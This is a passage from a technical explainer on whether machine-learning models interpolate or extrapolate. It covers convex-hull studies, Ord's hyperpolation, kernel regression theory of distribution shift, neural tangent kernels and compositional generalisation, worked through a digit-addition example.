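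Images may lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel values. Balestriero and colleagues show that this doesn't make interpolation easier if the manifold bends through many dimensions. A circle is one-dimensional, for example, but no point on it is a weighted average of other points on it. When they sampled points from a one-dimensional curve winding through a larger space, the number of samples needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the dimension of that space. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions to the surrounding space didn't change the number needed.

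Real images behaved in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (a large photograph collection). They cut out the centre of each image, or shrank the whole image, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more pixel values, and became negligible with far fewer values than a full image has. However, their largest patches had only 147 values, which is 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet one.

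Perhaps interpolation happens in a learned space instead. To check, Balestriero and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet that turns each image into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and repeated the count:

| Test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

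A point inside the hull in all 512 dimensions is also inside it in any subset of those dimensions, so the shares for the full space can be no higher than these. When 30 random mixtures of pixels were used instead, 15% of CIFAR images and 22% of ImageNet images were inside the hull. For those two datasets, the learned space was therefore no closer to interpolation than the pixels were.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the models people use are extrapolating, meaning that they predict outside the convex hull of their training data, and that extrapolation in this sense is therefore a poor indicator of how well a model generalises. The second conclusion is more useful. Even a program that copies the label of the most similar training image extrapolates on practically every test image, so this is not a particular strength of neural networks. People who say that learned models cannot extrapolate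 must be using a different definition.

### How far outside

Calling a test image extrapolation would be rather pedantic if it were only just outside the hull. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far test images were from the hull. All test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were outside it in pixel space and in a wavelet space, which describes an image by its patterns at different scales. The CIFAR-10 test images were also all outside it in the space of the 64 numbers that a trained network computes just before its output.

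In pixel space, the convex hull of the CIFAR-10 training set is 13,621 units across at its widest, and two training images are 4,838 units apart on average. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that test images lie outside the hull by 1% to 27% of this width, and by 10% on average, which is a small but not negligible distance. When Yousefzadeh randomly shuffled the pixel values in all the images, these distances became orders of magnitude larger.

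The point of the hull nearest to a test image is a blend of training images, 26 of them in one example. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick gave a trained network these blends in place of the CIFAR-10 test images, its accuracy fell from above 90%, on images outside the hull, to 33% on its surface. The test is a little unfair because the blends look vague and people would struggle with them too. But it shows a problem with using the hull in pixel space, since a weighted average of photographs usually doesn't depict anything.

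Distance from the hull works somewhat better in a learned space. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) found that, in the network's 64-dimensional feature space, most test images were relatively close to the hull, while ambiguous images were far from it. But adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it, moved images towards the hull. A misclassified image can therefore be closer to the training data by this measure than the correctly classified original.

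Yousefzadeh and Mollick also suggest that deep networks have a larger advantage over simple models on tasks that need more extrapolation. On FICO's credit-risk dataset, where simple models do as well as deep ones, 46% of the test cases were inside the hull and the rest were outside by only 1.5% of its width on average. The evidence comes almost entirely from this dataset and CIFAR-10, which differ in many other ways, so the suggestion is at best a hypothesis.

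### A space in which the same images are inside

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, constructed a feature space in which test images fall inside the hull, an idea Yousefzadeh and Mollick dismiss as "imaginary". He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer, and froze them. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 activities into a few numbers and reconstructs them from those numbers. He fed the reconstructed activities to the rest of the original network. If accuracy stayed the same, the few numbers had kept the information needed for classification.

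Eight numbers were enough, sometimes four, and more accurate networks needed fewer. In these low-dimensional spaces, nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images. To explain how this fits with the earlier results, Bonnasse-Gahot uses an example of two units that each respond most strongly at a different place on a line. A point halfway between two training points on the line is inside their hull. But if we plot the activity of one unit against that of the other, the line becomes a curve, and the same point is no longer on the straight segment between the two training points. This is the same effect as with the digits, since only the coding of the inputs has changed.

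This answers the objection that no such space exists, but being inside the hull doesn't mean much there. In four or eight dimensions, tens of thousands of training images will enclose almost any new point from the same source. The autoencoder also gives every image a position, and an irrelevant picture can land in the middle of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues raise a related worry about popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They applied eight of these methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner is in the hull of the others, but many appeared to be surrounded in the resulting pictures.

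Bonnasse-Gahot's other experiment is more informative because it tested whether the test images inside the hull were the ones that the network got right. With 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images were inside. He fitted a statistical model that predicted a correct answer from hull membership, the distance to the nearest training image, and the interaction of the two. Distance was the better predictor. Networks were more likely to classify an image correctly if it was close to a training image, whether it was inside or outside the hull, while the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. The main exceptions were on CIFAR-10, for some distance measures with one type of network that performed poorly there.

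The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bonnasse-Gahot says that networks interpolate and Balestriero and colleagues say that they extrapolate, but both find that whether a test point lies inside the convex hull of the training data is a poor predictor of accuracy. Distance to the training data is a better predictor, as Li and colleagues also found for materials. However, Bonnasse-Gahot measured this distance in the trained network's internal representations, so people using it to settle a dispute would first have to agree on which network to use.

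### Mixing whole distributions

Training data often come in groups, such as scans from several hospitals. The same geometry then applies to the groups' distributions instead of to single inputs. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, count a test distribution as an interpolation if it is a mixture of the training distributions $p^e$:

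$$p^\lambda=\sum_e \lambda_e\,p^e,\qquad \lambda_e\ge 0,\qquad \sum_e\lambda_e=1$$

If a hospital draws 30% of its patients from hospital A's population and 70% from hospital B's, it is an interpolation of the two. For extrapolation, the weights on A and B must still sum to 1 but may be negative, down to some limit $-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, the weights could be 1.5 on A and $-0.5$ on B.

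The coloured digits from the previous section show how the limit $\alpha$ measures the size of a shift. In mixtures of the two training domains, between 80% and 90% of zeros are red. To reach the unseen domain's 10%, we need 8 times the 80% domain minus 7 times the 90% domain, because 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1. So $\alpha$ must be at least 7, which is a very large extrapolation.

However, this version of extrapolation doesn't cover inputs outside the support of the training distributions. If every training distribution gives 7 + 8 a probability of zero, so does every combination of them, even with negative weights. This version covers new proportions of familiar inputs and new relations between familiar inputs and labels, but none of the 25 held-out sums.

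Rosenfeld and colleagues use it to examine the common belief that extrapolation is much harder than interpolation. A single test hardly separates the two. Suppose a model makes 5% errors in hospital A and 12% in hospital B, and an adversary picks the worst distribution allowed. Under interpolation, the worst mixture is hospital B alone, with 12% errors. Under extrapolation with $\alpha=0.5$, the worst case is 1.5 × 12% − 0.5 × 5% = 15.5%, which also depends only on the two known error rates.

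They therefore let the contest run for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner picks parameters $\hat\beta_t$, the adversary picks a distribution, and the learner suffers the risk $f_t(\hat\beta_t)$ on it. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best in hindsight:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\hat\beta_t)-\min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta)$$

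If the adversary may only mix the training distributions, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee grows like $\log T$. Ordinary training on everything seen so far achieves this rate, so no other algorithm can improve on its guarantee by more than a constant factor.

Negative weights make the problem computationally much harder. If the adversary can react to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round will shrink to zero. If the adversary must fix all its moves in advance, such a guarantee is possible but NP-hard to achieve, so no efficient algorithm is known. With unlimited computing power, a learner could then keep its total regret to about $\sqrt{T}$ by adding noise to ordinary training. Ignoring constants, the average regret over 10,000 rounds would be about 0.001 for interpolation ($\log T / T$) and 0.01 for extrapolation ($\sqrt{T} / T$), so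 extrapolation also needs more data to reach the same average regret.

Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the loss for each training distribution is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters, so its minimum is easy to compute. A mixture of these losses is also bowl-shaped, but subtracting one from another can produce a function with many separate dips, which is why extrapolation is harder. Neural networks generally don't have bowl-shaped losses even in ordinary training, so the gap in difficulty between interpolation and extrapolation may be different for them. Also, low regret only means doing nearly as well as the best single model, which may itself do badly.

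### Hyperpolation

Some tests vary something that was constant throughout training. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, puts these in a separate category called hyperpolation. He defines it using the affine hull, the set of all weighted combinations of the data whose weights sum to 1, with negative weights allowed. The affine hull of two points is the whole line through them, and the affine hull of three points not on a line is a plane. Predicting for a new input is interpolation if the input is in the convex hull, extrapolation if it is in the affine hull but not the convex hull, and hyperpolation if it is outside both.

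The harder tests from the first section fall into different categories. With digits coded as numbers, the affine hull of the training pairs is the whole plane, so 7 + 8 and 12 + 7 are both extrapolation. In one-hot coding, 7 + 8 is also extrapolation, because its code equals the code for 7 + 0 plus the code for 0 + 8 minus the code for 0 + 0. But 3 + 4 + 2 needs a third coordinate, which is 0 for every training pair. All the training data lie in one plane and (3, 4, 2) lies above it, so the third-addend test is hyperpolation. III + IV has no position relative to the data until we choose a coding for Roman numerals.

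It isn't obvious that data in a plane can tell us anything about points off the plane. One of Ord's examples shows how they might. Suppose that we have measured a function only along the line $y=1$, where it follows the curve $\sqrt{x^2+1}$, a hyperbola. We could extend it by copying the same curve to every other value of $y$, which is known as extrusion. Or we could treat the 1 as a value of $y^2$ and propose

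$$f(x,y)=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$$

This surface is a cone, and $f$ is the distance from the origin. Both functions fit every measurement, but at the point (3, 4) the cone gives 5 and extrusion gives about 3.16. Ord prefers the cone because it is simpler than the slice we started from and has no arbitrary constant. People can make the same inference when they see the hyperbolic edge of a lamp's light on a wall and work out the cone of light in the room.

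The example depends on a symmetry, though. It is reasonable to treat $y$ like $x$ because both are directions in space. If the new coordinate were temperature, there would be no particular reason to prefer $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. Addition is also symmetric, because swapping the two digits never changes the sum, so it is natural to treat a third addend like the other two and answer 9. But $a+b$, which gives 7, and $a+b+5c$, which gives 17, fit the training data equally well.

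A reader in an online discussion of *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* objected more broadly that there are reasonable ways to interpolate between any set of points, whereas Ord's method works only where the data happen to be a slice of something simpler. The reader added that extrusion always works but is trivial. Ord more or less accepts this, saying that hyperpolation has no unique solution and that he suspects extrusion may be the best guess whenever the whole is not simpler than the slice.

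The data also do not determine which dimension is the new one. The training sums all have two addends, but they are also all in base ten, in Arabic numerals and without brackets, and a test could vary any of these. Hyperpolation also includes trivial changes. The corner pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so classifying an ordinary digit with a faint grey speck in one corner counts as hyperpolation. Ord suggests extending the definition to curved manifolds, which would suit real data better but would require knowing the manifold.

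Whether a task counts as hyperpolation also depends on what counts as one example. Ord describes turning a photograph into a video as hyperpolation because a single frame contains no information about other times. Models can do this quite well, which he explains by their having learned from many videos, each showing how a frame continues. The task is therefore hyperpolation relative to the photograph, but it may be mostly interpolation and extrapolation relative to the training set. Similarly, a model that can add in two steps can work out 3 + 4 + 2 without leaving the training plane, since 3 + 4 and 7 + 2 are both training pairs.

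Ord suspected in 2024 that generative models lacked fundamental creativity because they were bad at hyperpolation. He found it suggestive that such models seemed to have produced no new results in mathematics or science. The proofs of 2026 have removed that evidence. We cannot tell whether any of them counts as hyperpolation, because nobody has coordinates for the space of mathematical ideas. Ord also observes that a Bayesian would use the same calculation for interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation: start with a probability for each possible function, update on the data and read off the prediction at the new point. The answer to 3 + 4 + 2 then depends on how probable $a+b+c$ was compared with $a+b+5c$ before any data arrived, which we cannot work out from the position of the new point.

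## Kernel methods: similarity made exact

A kernel goes further than the position of a new input, because it fixes how much each training answer counts there. It is a function $K(x,x')$ that takes two inputs and returns a number for their similarity. The function must amount to a dot product of features, which are numbers $\psi_j$ computed from each input:

$$K(x,x')=\sum_j \psi_j(x)\,\psi_j(x')$$

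Kernel regression considers the functions that are weighted sums of these features, and picks the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\lVert f\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert f\rVert^2$ is the smallest sum of squared feature weights that produces $f$, and the number $\lambda$, called the ridge, sets how strongly the method prefers small weights to a perfect fit. The solution is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(\mathbf{K}+\lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}y$$

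where $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of similarities between training inputs and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Every prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the training data, so once we have chosen $K$ and $\lambda$, there is nothing left to decide when a new input arrives.

People usually choose the kernel by hand to suit their data, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains. With the popular Gaussian kernel, such as $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ in one dimension, the closest training points influence the prediction most. Suppose we have two training points, $y=-1$ at $x=-1$ and $y=1$ at $x=1$, and a ridge close to zero. The Gaussian kernel then predicts 0.69 at $x=2$ and 0.01 at $x=4$, whereas the linear kernel $xx'$ gives a straight line and predicts 2 and 4. Neither produces one of Howard's wild curves, though other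 kernels would.

The same freedom exists in digit addition. Let us write each question as $(a,b,c)$, with $c=0$ if there is no third addend. All four of these kernels reproduce the 75 training sums, but they disagree elsewhere:

| Kernel | Answer to 7 + 8 | Answer to 3 + 4 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the questions are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $aa'+bb'+cc'$ | 15 | 7 |
| $(a+b+c)(a'+b'+c')$ | 15 | 9 |
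| $g(a,b)\,g(a',b')$ | 3 | 7 |

The top kernel is the look-up table. The one below it ignores the third addend, because $c$ is zero in every training question and so never affects the similarity. Ord's extrusion also ignores the third addend. The kernel $(a+b+c)(a'+b'+c')$ has the symmetry between addends built in. Nobody would choose the kernel made from $g$, but the training data don't rule it out.

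### Patterns and the order of learning

A kernel also determines what a model learns first. An eigenfunction $\phi$ is a pattern that keeps its shape when we average it over the training distribution $p$, using the kernel as the weight:

$$\int K(x,x')\,\phi(x')\,p(x')\,dx'=\eta\,\phi(x)$$

The number $\eta$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. We can choose and scale the patterns so that, on the training distribution, each has a mean square of 1 and the product of any two different patterns has a mean of zero. The kernel is then the sum of $\eta_\rho\,\phi_\rho(x)\,\phi_\rho(x')$ over all patterns. We can also write the true function as a weighted sum of the patterns, $\sum_\rho a_\rho\phi_\rho(x)$, as long as they can express it.

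For example, let the training inputs be uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the kernel be $1+xx'$. The patterns are the constant 1, with eigenvalue 1, and the line $\sqrt3\,x$, with eigenvalue 1/3. If the training inputs were instead uniform on $[-0.1,0.1]$, the line's eigenvalue would be 100 times smaller. The eigenvalues therefore depend on the training distribution as well as on the kernel.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculate how much of each pattern the model recovers from $P$ training examples. Averaged over possible training sets, the share is

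$$\frac{P\eta_\rho}{P\eta_\rho+\kappa}$$

The number $\kappa$ acts as an effective ridge. It solves $\kappa=\lambda+\kappa\sum_\rho \eta_\rho/(P\eta_\rho+\kappa)$, so it is roughly the actual ridge $\lambda$ plus the eigenvalues of all the patterns not yet learned. If $\kappa$ were 1, ten examples would recover 77% of a pattern with eigenvalue 1/3, but only 3% of one whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller.

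If a pattern's eigenvalue is zero, the model cannot learn it from any amount of training data. The term that separates $g$ from ordinary addition, $h(a,b)=\max(0,a-4)\cdot\max(0,b-4)$, is zero on every training pair. If we add it as an extra feature to the kernel $aa'+bb'$, the model gives it no weight and predicts 15 for 7 + 8. That happens to be right if the true function is addition, but if it is $g$, the average squared error on the 25 held-out pairs is 121 however many training examples we draw.

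In high dimensions, learning patterns in order of eigenvalue can take a very large number of examples. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) summarises results for kernels that depend only on the dot product of two inputs, and data that have no preferred direction. With about $d^\ell$ examples in $d$ dimensions, such a kernel learns at most the part of the target that a polynomial of degree $\ell$ can express. For inputs with 1,000 coordinates, quadratic patterns need roughly a million examples and cubic ones roughly a billion.

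### The overlap matrix

Canatar and colleagues consider a model trained on $P$ examples from $p$, whose labels are the true function plus noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$. They then test it on a different distribution $\tilde p$ and calculate the squared error, averaged over training sets. Let $r_\rho$ be the part of each coefficient that the model has, on average, failed to learn:

$$r_\rho=\frac{\kappa}{P\eta_\rho+\kappa}\,a_\rho$$

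With the terms collected, their formula is

$$E=\sum_{\rho,\sigma}O_{\rho\sigma}\,r_\rho r_\sigma+\frac{\gamma'}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon^2+\sum_\rho r_\rho^2\Big)$$

The sum over pairs of patterns is the error of the average model. The rest comes from the luck of the draw, since different training sets give different models. The test distribution enters only through the overlap matrix $O$, whose entries are the average products of two patterns over the test inputs:

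$$O_{\rho\sigma}=\int \tilde p(x)\,\phi_\rho(x)\,\phi_\sigma(x)\,dx$$

Without a shift, $O$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The quantity $\gamma$ is the sum over patterns $\rho$ of $P\eta_\rho^2/(P\eta_\rho+\kappa)^2$, and $\gamma'$ is the same sum with each term multiplied by $O_{\rho\rho}$.

Now train on inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$, with the patterns 1 and $\sqrt3\,x$, and test on inputs uniform on $[1,2]$. The constant's entry stays at 1. The entry for the line is the average of $3x^2$ between 1 and 2, which is 7, so the squared error in the line's coefficient counts seven times as much as before the shift. The off-diagonal entries are the average of $\sqrt3\,x$, about 2.6. If the unlearned parts are $r_0$ for the constant and $r_1$ for the line, the error of the average model goes from $r_0^2+r_1^2$ to

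$$r_0^2+5.2\,r_0r_1+7\,r_1^2$$

With $r_0=r_1=0.1$, the shift raises this error from 0.02 to 0.13. But with $r_0=0.26$ and $r_1=-0.1$, it lowers the error from 0.078 to 0.0025. In that case the fitted line crosses the true line at $x=1.5$, in the middle of the test range, so the model is more accurate on the test range than on the training range.

The reweighting formula for covariate shift could not have given these numbers, because nearly all the test inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution. The overlap matrix doesn't require dividing by $p(x)$, only the values of the patterns on $[1,2]$, which we can compute from the kernel. But we must assume that the true function is the same mixture of patterns beyond 1 as before it. If the true function is a line that goes flat at $x=1$, the calculation is wrong, and we could not detect the error from the training data.

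Canatar and colleagues derived the formula using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. They also assumed a kernel without a constant pattern. The two-pattern example includes a constant pattern, but it uses only the error of the average model, which is exact for given values of $r_0$ and $r_1$.

### Tests on simple functions and digits

Even a function with only one input can take many training examples to extrapolate. Canatar and colleagues used a kernel made of waves of different frequencies and a smooth periodic target. When the training inputs covered the whole test interval evenly, one example per feature was enough to recover the target. When they covered only part of it, the model needed between 100 and 250 examples per feature to match the target outside that part. Over a short interval, some combinations of waves almost cancel out, which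 makes their eigenvalues nearly zero. A linear kernel with a linear target did not need the extra examples, because a line has the same slope everywhere.

Matching the training distribution to the test distribution isn't always best. In a simulation with 120 inputs, the target depended strongly on 40 of them and weakly on another 20. With fewer than 60 examples, training data that varied only in the 40 strong inputs gave a lower error than data that varied in all 60 relevant inputs, even though the test data varied in all 120. With more examples the advantage disappeared, because a model can't learn the effect of an input that never varies.

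Canatar and colleagues also tested their formula on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten 8s and 9s, labelled −1 and 1. They kept the training distribution uniform over these images and used the formula to search for test distributions that would minimise or maximise the error. Then they ran kernel regression and trained neural networks with 2,000 units in each hidden layer. The errors of both methods closely matched the predictions, and the favourable test distribution gave a lower error than the training distribution.

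This is strong evidence for the formula, but a lower error after a shift is less impressive than it sounds. When the search ran for longer, the favourable distribution concentrated on a single image, which amounts to testing the model only on the image where its error is lowest. Also, both distributions only reweighted the same 1,000 images, so no test image was outside the support of the training distribution.

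In a smaller experiment, Canatar and colleagues did go outside the training distribution. They added noise to images, kept the noisy ones that the kernel model misclassified, and gave these zero probability in training. These images received much more weight in the search for an unfavourable test distribution than in the search for a favourable one. The experiment used the images' correct labels, which the formula always requires because its coefficients $a_\rho$ cannot be calculated without the true function.

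They also fixed the test distribution and searched for the best training distribution. With 30 training examples, the distribution they found favoured digits close to the average of their class. Kernel regression and neural networks trained on it both made smaller errors than with uniform sampling. Training distributions chosen for a small number of examples could do worse than uniform sampling when more examples were available.

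### From kernels to wide networks

A theory of kernel regression can predict the errors of neural networks because of the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Let $f_w(x)$ be a network with parameters $w$, and let $\nabla_w f_w(x)$ list how much the output at $x$ would change if we nudged each parameter. The tangent kernel is the dot product of two such lists:

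$$K_w(x,x')=\nabla_w f_w(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_w(x')$$

Gradient descent trains the network by moving its parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. A small step to correct the output at a training input $x_i$ also changes the output at $x$, by an amount proportional to $K_w(x,x_i)$. Two inputs are therefore similar in this sense if training on one changes the output at the other.

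The tangent kernel generally changes as the parameters move, but in a very wide network with suitable scaling, each parameter has to move only slightly to fit the training data, so the kernel stays almost fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* goes through the proof, which has to avoid circular reasoning because the parameters stay close to their starting values if the kernel is stable, and the kernel is stable if the parameters stay close. With a fixed kernel, the training error along each eigenvector of the similarity table shrinks like $e^{-\mu t}$, where $\mu$ is proportional to the eigenvalue and $t$ is training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues earlier in training, just as it needs fewer examples to learn them. The result is kernel regression, and researchers call this kind of training "lazy".

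Canatar and colleagues use the overlap matrix to predict how changing the length of the inputs affects the error of a lazy network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If the training inputs all have length $R$ and the test inputs have length $\tilde R$, every diagonal entry of the matrix is $\tilde R^2/R^2$ and all the others are zero. Test inputs twice as long as the training inputs therefore produce four times the squared error, provided that the true function also scales with length.

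### Is every trained model a kernel machine?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extends the connection to networks of any width. Instead of requiring the tangent kernel to stay fixed, he adds it up along the path $w(t)$ that the parameters take during training. This gives the path kernel:

$$K^{\text{path}}(x,x')=\int K_{w(t)}(x,x')\,dt$$

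For infinitely small training steps, he proves that the trained model's output is

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i)+b$$

where $b$ is the output of the untrained model and $a_i$ is an average of how strongly the loss was pushing on example $i$. The proof follows from the step-by-step picture above. Each step changes the output at $x$ by a sum over training examples, and adding up the steps gives the final output.

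Domingos draws large conclusions from this. He writes that kernel machines simply memorise the data and match new inputs against it. He argues that this explains why deep networks are brittle on inputs far from their training examples, and that it casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations. If he is right, the theorem supports Howard.

But the theorem also holds for models that extrapolate perfectly. A linear model trained on the 75 digit pairs has the ordinary dot product as its path kernel, and it gets all 25 held-out sums right. Being a kernel machine therefore doesn't make a model brittle. Brittleness requires a kernel whose similarity falls off with distance, like the Gaussian, and the path kernel doesn't have to be of that kind. Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart as inputs but close together in gradient space.

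In Domingos's theorem, as he acknowledges, $a_i$ and $b$ depend on $x$, whereas the weights $\alpha_i$ in ordinary kernel regression are the same for every new input. The path kernel also depends on the whole course of training, so we can calculate it only after training the model, when we could simply run the model on $x$. The theorem helps trace an output back to training examples, but it doesn't let us predict how the model will generalise.

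### Networks that change their kernel

The main objection to kernel theory is that useful networks learn features, which changes their tangent kernel during training. A very small network is enough to show this. Let $f(x)=u\,(v_1x_1+v_2x_2)$, with three parameters. Its tangent kernel is

$$(v_1x_1+v_2x_2)(v_1x_1'+v_2x_2')+u^2\,(x_1x_1'+x_2x_2')$$

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ start at zero, the initial kernel weights both coordinates equally. Suppose the correct answer is $2x_1$, the coordinates are uncorrelated, and training ends at $u=2$, $v_1=1$, $v_2=0$. The kernel is then $5x_1x_1'+4x_2x_2'$, which gives more weight to similarity in $x_1$, the coordinate that determines the answer.

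According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and a kernel that moves towards the target can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, work out what happens in a two-layer network after one large training step. The labels depend on the input only through its position along one direction $w^*$. If $k_0$ is the kernel before the step, the kernel afterwards is approximately

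$$k_1(x,x')=k_0\big(\Gamma^{1/2}x,\ \Gamma^{1/2}x'\big),\qquad \Gamma=A\,\mathbf{I}+B\,w^*w^{*\top}$$

The network compares inputs as before, but first stretches them along $w^*$. This can greatly reduce the data needed. A learner that finds this direction needs a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, while a fixed kernel would need unlimited data to reach arbitrary precision.

How much this matters depends on the network and the task. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reviews work showing that, for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, rescaling a fixed kernel is enough to capture much of the generalisation error. That may help explain why Canatar and colleagues found such good agreement on handwritten digits, and it is a reason not to expect the same agreement for networks that learn more elaborate features.

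Feature learning helps with some new inputs. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies how networks decide whether two symbols are the same. Networks that learned features reached the best possible test accuracy once they had seen enough symbols. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations and needed far more training symbols, with the number growing with the input dimension.

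But features that suit one task can be bad for another. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 while varying a scale factor that controls how much the features change. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its final features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved as the scale factor rose to around 0.1, but had dropped sharply by about 1. Accuracy on the original classes kept improving over the same range, even when the images were blurred or otherwise corrupted. So the best amount of feature learning depends on the shift, and someone who tested only on corrupted images would have chosen a network that does badly on new classes.

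This may happen because stretching the kernel along the directions that matter for the old task makes other directions count for less, and a new task may depend on those other directions. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) calculates the stretch exactly for one simple model. The kernel starts as the identity matrix and gains a term in the direction of the first task's labels, of size $\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2}-1$, where $\gamma_0$ is the strength of feature learning. This size is about 0.4 when $\gamma_0 = 1$ and about 9 when $\gamma_0 = 10$. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that, depending on the task, a regime between lazy training and full feature learning can generalise best.

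These results don't yet give an overlap formula for networks that learn features. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact errors under covariate shift throughout training, but only for models with fixed random features. Lobo and colleagues let the features change, but draw all their data from one distribution. In the infinitely wide networks of the transfer-learning analysis, the kernel learned on the first task stays fixed afterwards, so training on the second task is ordinary kernel regression with that kernel. In principle, the formula from Canatar and colleagues should apply to the second task, but someone would first have to work out the learned kernel.

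### A prediction both sides can compute

Two people who disagree about a model can each calculate the kernel's prediction for every test question in advance, without knowing the correct answers, if they agree on the training set, the kernel and the ridge penalty. How far a question lies outside the training distribution then no longer depends on anyone's judgement. To calculate the expected error, they must also agree on the true function, which is easy for addition but hard for most questions people care about.

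They may well disagree about the kernel. Someone who thinks the model has only memorised sums will propose the look-up kernel, and someone who thinks it has learned to add will propose $(a+b+c)(a'+b'+c')$. Stating the kernels still helps, because the first gives 0 for 7 + 8 and the second gives 15, so the model's answer can count against one of them. An answer of 15 wouldn't show that the second kernel is right about 3 + 4 + 2, since $aa'+bb'+cc'$ also gives 15 for 7 + 8.

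For a wide network trained lazily, the two sides don't need to propose kernels, because they can calculate the tangent kernel before training starts. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial LLM, and even its developer would get only the kernel at the start of training, which may be very different from the final one. For LLMs, a kernel therefore mainly serves to turn a vague claim about similarity into specific answers that a test can contradict.

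## New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalisation means responding correctly to new combinations of components that each appeared in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) gives the usual conditions for testing it. The training set must contain every component and every combination rule used in the test set, but none of the test combinations. The question 7 + 8 meets these conditions, but 3 + 4 + 2 doesn't, because no training question combines three digits.

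People who disagree about LLMs disagree most about new combinations of familiar parts. Howard calls recombination interpolation, while Fu and Liu describe the ability to recombine known components as extrapolation beyond the data. The convex hull test can't settle which word is right, because its result depends on how the inputs are coded. It is more useful to ask which new combinations a given learner will get right, and for one class of kernel models this question has an exact answer.

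### One value per component

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, study kernels that depend only on how many components two inputs share. They call the underlying representations compositionally structured. For example, when digits are one-hot coded, 7 is no more similar to 8 than to 0, and the sum 7 + 8 is equally similar to 7 + 0 and 3 + 8 because it shares one digit with each.

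Let $\kappa_0$, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ be the similarity of two questions that share no digits, one digit or both digits, counting only digits in the same position. No training question shares both digits with 7 + 8. The usual kernel prediction, a weighted sum of similarities to the training questions, therefore reduces to

$$f(7,8)=\kappa_0\sum_i\alpha_i+(\kappa_1-\kappa_0)\,(A_7+B_8)$$

where $A_7$ is the sum of the weights $\alpha_i$ of all training questions that start with 7, and $B_8$ is the same sum for those that end with 8. So the model has one value for a 7 in first place and one for an 8 in second place, and on an unseen pair it can only add them to a constant. On a training pair it can also use a value for the pair itself, which is why it can fit any training data at all.

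With more than two components, the model can also use values for smaller combinations that it has seen. If $z_J$ is the part of the input $z$ made up of the components in the set $J$, the theorem is

$$f(z)=\sum_{J\ \text{seen in training}} f_J(z_J)$$

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity, a conjunction being any particular combination of components.

Suppose the model fits the 75 training pairs using only single-digit values. Its answer to 7 + 8 then follows from three training answers:

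$$f(7,8)=f(7,0)+f(0,8)-f(0,0)$$

For addition this gives 7 + 8 − 0 = 15, and the same calculation gives the correct answer for the other 24 held-out sums. The rival function $g$ is not additive on the held-out pairs, so this model cannot learn it.

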